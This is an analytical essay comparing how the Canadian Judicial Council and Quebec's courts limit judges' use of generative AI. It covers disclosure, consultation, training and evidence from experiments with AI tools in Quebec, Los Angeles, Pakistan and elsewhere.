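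Lee thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail this test, but that goes too far for most uses of AI. A judge can copy pages from one side's brief without automatically losing the benefit of the presumption, so using a program to improve a few sentences should not matter. A judgment that rests on an invented case is easier to challenge, because looking up the case would have shown the judge that it did not exist. Even then, the party challenging the judgment would have to show that the invented case mattered to the result. If it supported a minor point that is correct anyway, an appeal court might well let the judgment stand. Lee accepts this possibility but considers it unlikely.

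Lee's argument about disclosure is stronger. Quebec's courts do not require judges to disclose that they used AI, and the Council does not generally require it either. Lee points out that the losing side therefore cannot know how the judge produced the reasons, and that the only reliable sign of AI use is a false citation. Lawyers must do extra checking that a short notice from the court could have told them to do.

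The problem goes beyond citations, since a judgment based on an incomplete summary may contain no false statements. The *Cojocaru* test is of little use to a litigant who doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

Lee would like a disclaimer when a judge has used AI. Salyzyn suggests in the September interview that courts should develop and publish internal policies on judges' use of AI. Such policies would be easier to introduce than disclaimers because nobody would have to decide whether a spelling correction counts as AI use, but a litigant couldn't learn from them how AI was used in a particular case. Courts could sensibly combine a published policy for routine uses with a notice in the judgment if AI summarised or compared disputed evidence.

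Lee attributes judges' temptation to use AI partly to their workload. Canadian courts have too many cases and too few judges and staff, so a tool that could cut four hours of drafting to forty minutes is bound to appeal to judges. Lee writes that the guidelines put "a professional restraint" on a workload problem that governments created. This is a fair criticism of relying on limits alone, because some judges will keep looking for shortcuts if the backlog stays the same.

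### The Federal Court's promise to consult

The Federal Court has limited its own use of AI differently. On 20 December 2023, it published a notice to parties about their use of AI and interim principles on its own use, according to Cassels' *Federal Court provides guidance on artificial intelligence in court proceedings*. Torys' *Is AI judging me?* says that in those principles the court undertook not to use AI in decision-making without first consulting the public, and committed to principles for internal administrative use, including accuracy, transparency and keeping a human involved.

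The court has promised to consult before using AI in its decisions, but it has not ruled out using it. Consultation would let people who are likely to appear in court object to a tool before the court adopts it. Someone challenging the refusal of their immigration application, for example, may have strong views about a program summarising the most painful parts of their life. Neither the Council nor Quebec's courts require such consultation before judges use AI.

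The Federal Court's promise leaves open what counts as decision-making. Writing the reasons for judgment clearly counts and scheduling a hearing clearly does not, but summarising the evidence falls in between. If choosing what to include in a summary is already a judgment about relevance, the court should consult the public before its judges use AI to summarise disputed evidence. If summarising is clerical, as the Council's classification implies, the court could introduce AI summaries under the principles for administrative use. The Council's advice that summaries are appropriate also applies to the Federal Court's judges, because they are federally appointed. The court should say which reading it intends before they start relying on that advice.

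### Shniger's reply

The Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger, who studies how to make law and policy easier to use, accepts that judges should not let AI reason, weigh evidence or write their decisions. But he criticizes the Quebec guidelines because he thinks good guidance explains how to use something as well as how not to. He told Canadian Lawyer that the guidelines leave judges to either abstain from using AI whenever the rules are unclear or conclude that no use of it can comply.

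Shniger is right about much of the detail. The courts tell judges to vet documents from the parties before giving them to an AI tool, but do not explain how to find hidden instructions. Judges may use AI to summarise testimony but may not submit notes on a current case. "Take away notes, documents, and confidential information, and what remains?" Shniger asks. Very little remains for a case the judge is about to decide. According to the courts' own checklist, hardly any material connected with a judge's deliberations is safe to submit.

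He overstates the point when he calls the document a list of prohibitions and risks. It also lists five permitted tasks, and the checklist contains some practical instruction. For example, judges should check every citation at its source and ask whether they could comfortably explain their use of AI to a colleague. Judges can also follow some prohibitions, such as the rule against pasting a draft judgment into a public chatbot, without training in how chatbots work.

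Shniger also objects to restricting AI to descriptive summaries because he says its strength is pointing out inconsistencies. This objection is about substance, although he says he objects only to the form. Quebec's courts discourage using AI to point out inconsistencies because whether a judge believes a witness often depends on them. The Council allows it as a high-risk use, so Shniger is closer to the Council on this point than to Quebec's courts.

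The Superior Court of Québec's own pilot best supports his view of teaching. The judges met every week to compare experiences and receive training on the risks, and through these meetings they discovered unplanned uses, such as transcribing scanned handwritten notes and making summary tables with references. The court concluded that such support is necessary for success. A Law360 Canada review of court policies on AI use by parties likewise recommends guidance that "teaches instead of simply warns".

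Quebec's courts have committed to regular training for judges, but they say it is meant to encourage caution and critical thinking "without promoting adoption". Judges don't have to complete any training before they use an AI tool. Requiring it would answer much of Shniger's criticism without loosening any limits, and the courts could start with the weekly meetings from the pilot.

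## What AI help does to judges' work

Quebec's courts worry that AI will affect how judges see the evidence, while the Council trusts judges to catch AI's mistakes by checking its output. Researchers have begun to test both ideas. Surveys of how many judges use AI can't show whether it improves their work, so researchers have to compare people who have AI help with similar people who don't. The two most useful comparisons come from Pakistan and California.

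### What Canadian courts use

In April 2026 the magazine Canadian Lawyer sent questions about generative AI to 51 Canadian courts, and 21 answered. Mach (2026), in *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, counts eleven courts whose judges follow the Council's 2024 guidelines. Six of these appear to be Nova Scotia courts, which all endorsed the guidelines after a single committee recommended them. The magazine last updated the results in September, before the second edition came out, so they can't reflect any effect of the Council's new encouragement.

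Only the appeal courts of British Columbia, Yukon and Quebec had rules on how law clerks may use AI. Yukon's court follows British Columbia's rules because the two share clerks. The lack of rules elsewhere matters even for judges who never use AI, because their clerks might.

Two Quebec courts tried AI and drew opposite conclusions. Several Court of Appeal judges tested legal AI software for several weeks, and the results worried the court enough that it barred judges, clerks and other staff from using it. The Superior Court built its own assistants for narrow tasks, and most of the volunteers who tried them wanted to keep them. The difference in tools may explain the different conclusions.

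Most of the AI that Canadian courts have adopted or are testing does clerical work. The table draws on Mach and on the *Répertoire d'initiatives liées à l'intelligence artificielle (l'IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires*, a directory by the Comité d'action, a national committee that helps courts modernise.

| Court or service | What the tool does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia court services | Reads responses to civil claims and files them automatically | On trial; staff review the entries it can't read accurately enough |
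| British Columbia Supreme Court | Produces rough trial transcripts for lawyers | Pilot |
| Federal Court of Appeal | Answers registry staff's questions about procedure | In use since January 2026 |
| Federal courts | Translates judgments | In use; legal translators revise every one |
| Nova Scotia Court of Appeal | Summarises the court's own decisions | Permanent after a pilot in which a judge approved each summary |
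| Prince Edward Island courts | Produces first drafts of transcripts | Tested; not yet good enough even for drafts |
| Supreme Court of the Northwest Territories | Turns speech into text | In use |

Quebec's courts tell judges to check an AI summary of testimony against a source such as the transcript. That check can miss an error if software also wrote the transcript. If the software left out the word "not" in a witness's answer, the summary would match the transcript and both would be wrong. A judge who relies on an AI transcript should therefore listen to the recording of any passage that matters. In early transcription tests, British Columbia's court services found that poor audio caused more trouble than accents did.

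The federal courts' translation project is a good model for a task the Council calls high-risk. Over six months in 2024, legal translators scored three commercial tools on 62 decisions from 13 areas of law. The courts' administration chose one and still has a translator go through every judgment sentence by sentence.

Ontario's provincial court has limited its judges' use of AI more tightly than the Council has, and Quebec's courts also want tighter limits. Law Times reports that the Ontario Court of Justice has issued eight pages of interim guidance, which is not public. Under its main rule, judges and justices of the peace are not to use generative AI for any task that "determines or shapes" the legal outcome, credibility or contested facts. The word "shapes" seems to rule out using AI to search for inconsistencies, and perhaps also to summarize disputed testimony.

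### How many judges use AI

Canadian Lawyer asked courts about their policies, which is a poor way to learn what individual judges do. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) asked American federal judges directly. In December 2025, they sent a short survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in their study population. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed.

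These figures are rough because the response rate was only 22.3%. The survey may have drawn more answers from judges who like AI, or missed some who use it quietly. It is also a year old. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that more federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge had used a tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

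Legal research was the most common use of AI among the American judges, reported by 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Quebec's courts mostly discourage using AI for legal research, and their guidelines largely limit it to documents that the judge has specified. More judges (39.8%) reported that others in their chambers used AI for research, which is another reason to have rules for clerks.

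Supervision was uneven. About 45% of the judges said their court administration had not provided any AI training, although three-quarters of those offered training attended it. About a quarter had no official AI policy for their chambers, and another 17.6% discouraged AI without formally prohibiting it.

Canadian judges may be similar. Before the Superior Court of Québec's pilot began, 13 of its volunteers answered a survey, and nine of them already used AI at least occasionally. Volunteers for an AI project are hardly typical, but their answers show that some judges would have used AI even without the pilot.

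### What the tools get wrong

The Superior Court of Québec tested its nine AI assistants with 90 questions. Five searched legal texts, such as the Criminal Code or the court's own family law manual. Those five quoted the expected passage word for word for all 50 of their questions, but answered only 31 completely. The family law assistant did worst, with four complete answers out of ten.

Omissions, which are harder to catch by checking, were far more common than inventions. The court did find that its citation assistant had made up an author's first name. It documented fewer than ten hallucinations across the tests and 893 sessions with judges, but that count includes only the errors that someone noticed. The court also wrote and marked the test questions itself, and it warns that judges' real questions are harder.

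The translation assistant scored full marks for fidelity to meaning on all ten test texts. Ten texts are too few to show that it is safe for judgments, but the result fits the judges' experience. They found the assistants most useful for rewording and translation and were less satisfied with them for legal research, for which 71% preferred a specialised tool from a Quebec legal information service.

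The pilot can't settle the argument about summaries, because the court had set the assistants to refuse to summarise long texts. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) addresses it more directly. The experiment tested AI summaries and AI highlighting of legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, on 206 law students. Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

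This is likely because readers of a highlighted document stay in the original text, while readers of a summary have to go back to it if they want to be sure. This was only one experiment with students, and a complaint is much shorter than Joanne's 900 pages, where a summary might save more time. Still, the result is awkward for the Council, which lists summaries among the appropriate uses partly because they are supposed to help judges work faster. It also suggests that courts should look for tools that mark the important passages in a file and leave the reading to the judge.

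### A test on debt cases in Los Angeles

The best evidence that AI can make legal review more accurate comes from default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant because the defendant never responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments over debts. Its staff spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen requirements.

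Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked how well the court was doing without AI by auditing 188 cases in which it had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 4% of them the court should have refused outright, for instance because the claim was too old. In another 10% the amount was too high, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. For these defendants, the alternative to AI was a four-minute review by a tired member of staff, rather than the careful judge with plenty of time whom critics of AI in courts often use as the comparison.

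The researchers then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build an assistant. For each requirement, the assistant states whether the file meets it and shows the supporting quotation or table, highlighted in the original document. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave about half of them access to the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case.

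Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was too old. A reader has to search a long file for these facts but can confirm them in seconds once someone points to the page.

The assistant helped less where it mattered most, in cases with a defect so serious that the court should have refused judgment. In 11 reviews of such cases, students with the assistant rejected nine and students without it rejected eight. The assistant helped much more with inflated claims, where students caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 of 18 without it. For the requirement that needed the most reasoning, whether the company could trace its ownership of the debt, both groups caught only half of the defective cases.

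The study strongly supports using AI to check a file against a list of factual requirements. Canadian courts have plenty of such work, including their own default judgments. The study gives much less support to using AI on disputed evidence, because a judge can't confirm that a witness was telling the truth by looking at a page in the file.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on working judges. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it relies on. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 got the chatbot and six evening classes on how to use it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

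Training increased judges' use of the tool. Those who had learned to use it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had taken only the general course. They also asked for more help with wording and summaries and put fewer open-ended legal questions to it, which their classes had warned often produce hallucinations. This result seems to strengthen both Shniger's complaint that Quebec's guidelines don't teach judges how to use AI and the case for compulsory training.

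Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of the judges had the chatbot and the training, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. The rate of appeals didn't rise. An AI grader compared each judge's judgments from before and after the training and found no decline in quality. The grader agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as they agreed with each other.

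The size of the increase is hard to believe, though. If the trained judges accounted for all of it, each resolved roughly 30% more cases while sending the tool about five prompts a week. The court records cover whole districts rather than individual judges, so something else may have improved in the districts with many volunteers, although their results in earlier years show no sign of it. A low appeal rate is also weak evidence of quality when litigants can't afford to appeal. The rate at which higher courts reverse the judgments is a better test, but Mehmood and colleagues say it may take years to learn that rate.

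Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, and the judges in the study decided an average of 115 cases a month with little research help. A Canadian superior court judge with a clerk has less to gain from a chatbot that explains the law.

The Pakistani judges' chat records contain the best evidence for stricter limits. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of the law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to do and wanted help writing it up. But in another fifth, Mehmood and colleagues found that judges asked the chatbot to do the substantive work, such as assessing which decision was right, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. They did this even though the system recorded every prompt. Both the Council and Quebec's courts rule out this kind of use.

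A court can limit delegation through the tool itself. JudgeGPT was instructed to help with all of a judge's work, including drafting. The Superior Court of Québec programmed its assistants to refuse requests for a decision, a draft judgment or an interpretation of a legal text. The court admits that a determined user could get around these refusals. Unlike a guideline, though, they would stop a judge who drifts into delegating late in the evening.

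### Do people notice when the tool is wrong?

The Council's advice and Quebec's both depend on people checking AI output, so it matters how well people check. In the Los Angeles experiment, students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. But on most requirements, they accepted its wrong answer in a few cases that students without the assistant had got right. They did so even though the tool showed them the evidence for each answer and they knew researchers were studying their decisions. The gains from the assistant's correct answers outweighed these losses.

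There is less evidence about judges, and most of it concerns an older kind of software. Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely an accused person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and concluded that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. He also found large gaps in the research on how judges respond to AI advice.

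This suggests that judges don't simply do what a program recommends, which seems to favour the Council. But a risk score is easy to disregard, because the judge sees it as one number beside the rest of the file. A judge can't disagree in the same way with something a summary has left out, like the physiotherapist's note in Joanne's records.

Judges are open to this kind of influence. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 American magistrate judges that found anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later estimates towards it, and framing, in which the wording of a problem changes the answer. The study didn't involve AI, but if a program's range of damages for Joanne's shoulder is the first figure the judge sees, there is good reason to expect it to act as an anchor, even if the judge then looks up every case on the list.

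The order in which judges work may therefore matter as much as the checking. Justice Lauwers told the June webinar about studies in which people who went to AI first understood the problem poorly and forgot the answers, while those who used it to test their own work produced better results. He wants judges to use AI in the second way. Quebec's checklist likewise advises judges to analyse a case before consulting the tool, and the Council could adopt this approach without moving any task to a different list.

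The Los Angeles assistant, the Quebec assistants and JudgeGPT all ran on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Newer models are much more capable, so the error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to what a court could buy today. The findings about how people use AI will probably stay relevant longer. Judges may even check a tool that is wrong once in 500 answers less carefully than one that is wrong once in 20, because they will so rarely find an error.

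### AI models and judges on the same case

Posner and Saran (2025) asked AI to decide a case rather than assist a judge. In *Judge AI*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether precedent favoured one side and whether that side was sympathetic. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, much as law students had. Changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

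Whether the judges or the model did better depends on what judges are supposed to do. Someone who thinks they should apply the law as written may prefer the model. Quebec's courts, which describe judging as a human act involving dignity and moral responsibility, would presumably say that the judges had noticed something real.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that three companies' models and 123 retired judges gave the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. It reports that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Consistency is valuable in sentencing because an offender's punishment shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. But a model can be consistently too harsh, and two fictional cases can't show whether it would be.

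Neither result bears directly on the Canadian disagreement, because nobody in it wants AI to decide cases. The sentencing study gives a little support to the Council's decision to let judges use AI to identify sentencing ranges. The appeal study is a reason for caution with summaries, because a model that gives no weight to sympathetic facts when it decides a case might also leave them out when it summarizes a file. Posner and Saran's experiment tested only decisions, however.

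### Rulings that American judges withdrew

The $120 million Quebec judgment now before the province's Court of Appeal is similar to cases in the United States. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who had to withdraw rulings because of AI errors. The rulings contained made-up quotations, misstated the outcomes of cases and referred to allegations that nobody had made.

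The litigants found the errors. They had the best reason to read the rulings closely, and they knew what they had and hadn't alleged. The judges withdrew the rulings, but this correction depended on parties who could recognise a false quotation and were willing to tell a judge about it, and someone like Joanne might do neither.

The inventions that lead to withdrawn rulings are probably less common than omissions. The tests in Quebec found many more omissions, which seldom leave a false statement for anyone to find.

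Lawyers who file invented cases can face fines and public embarrassment, while R Street notes that judges face few formal consequences. In January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, a bill that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI. It would put into law what the Council and Quebec's courts already advise, but it would do little about a judge who decides personally but relies on a bad memo.

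A technical fix may help more with invented authorities. Justice Fred Myers of the Ontario Superior Court said at the webinar that he would like the court's filing system to check every submission for hallucinations automatically. A court could run the same check on its own judgments before releasing them. This would have caught some of the American errors and would take judges almost no time, whichever guidelines they follow.

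### What the public thinks of AI-assisted decisions

The Council doesn't generally expect judges to disclose that they used AI. Experiments suggest that disclosure would do little to reduce people's trust in a judgment as long as a human makes the decision, though fear of losing that trust is one possible reason not to disclose.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had looked at an algorithm's recommendation. People rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. When a human reviewed its recommendation and kept the final say, the difference disappeared overall, although among Black liberals it only shrank. In an experiment with 264 people, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid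 Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that full automation made decisions seem less fair.

*The Rule of Law or Robots* used an experiment in Kenya to test the comparison the Council relies on. A nationally representative sample read about a law clerk whose research influenced a case, and people considered an AI clerk's influence no less legitimate than a human clerk's. This supports the Council's comparison as a description of what people will accept, but it can't show that an AI clerk is as safe as a human one, which depends on how the tools perform.

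NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* describes a study in which researchers varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, and found that this made no difference to how fair people thought the process was. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where a quick glance from a judge can make a bad algorithmic process look acceptable.

A notice saying only that "the judge used AI and reviewed the results" would probably do courts no harm, which weakens the case for not disclosing AI use. But unless it explained how the judge had checked the result, it might reassure people who ought to be asking questions. Courts can't rely on public opinion to keep judges careful, because the public doesn't seem to distinguish careful review from careless review.

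People in these experiments were rating other people's cases, and a father who has just lost custody may feel differently about the software that summarised his evidence. People can also tolerate AI in courts without being enthusiastic about it. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that only 31% of people in an American poll thought AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently.

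### Where the studies favour each side

The evidence favours the Council's position on editing, and on finding facts in a long file when the tool shows the judge the page. Judges in Quebec and Pakistan found help with wording useful, and the Los Angeles students became both faster and more accurate. These results don't support Quebec's rule against using AI to correct a draft judgment, so confidentiality is the only justification left for it. The evidence on training also supports teaching judges to use AI over mainly warning them about it.

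The stricter courts have the better case on any use of AI that comes close to the decision. A fifth of the prompts in Pakistan were for uses that everyone says judges must avoid, and even students who could see the evidence accepted some wrong answers. The stricter approach is also better for summaries when the testimony is in dispute. The one experiment that tested summaries separately found no benefit, and the Quebec tests suggest that their most likely fault is the one a judge is least able to spot.

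For several tasks on the Council's lists, there is no good study. None of these experiments tested whether sitting judges would notice that a summary of contested testimony left out something important. None measured whether a list of a witness's contradictions changes whom a judge believes, or whether an incomplete range of damages lowers an award. Translation has been tested more, but mostly with professional translators checking the results, and the Council's advice is also addressed to judges whose courts have no translators available.
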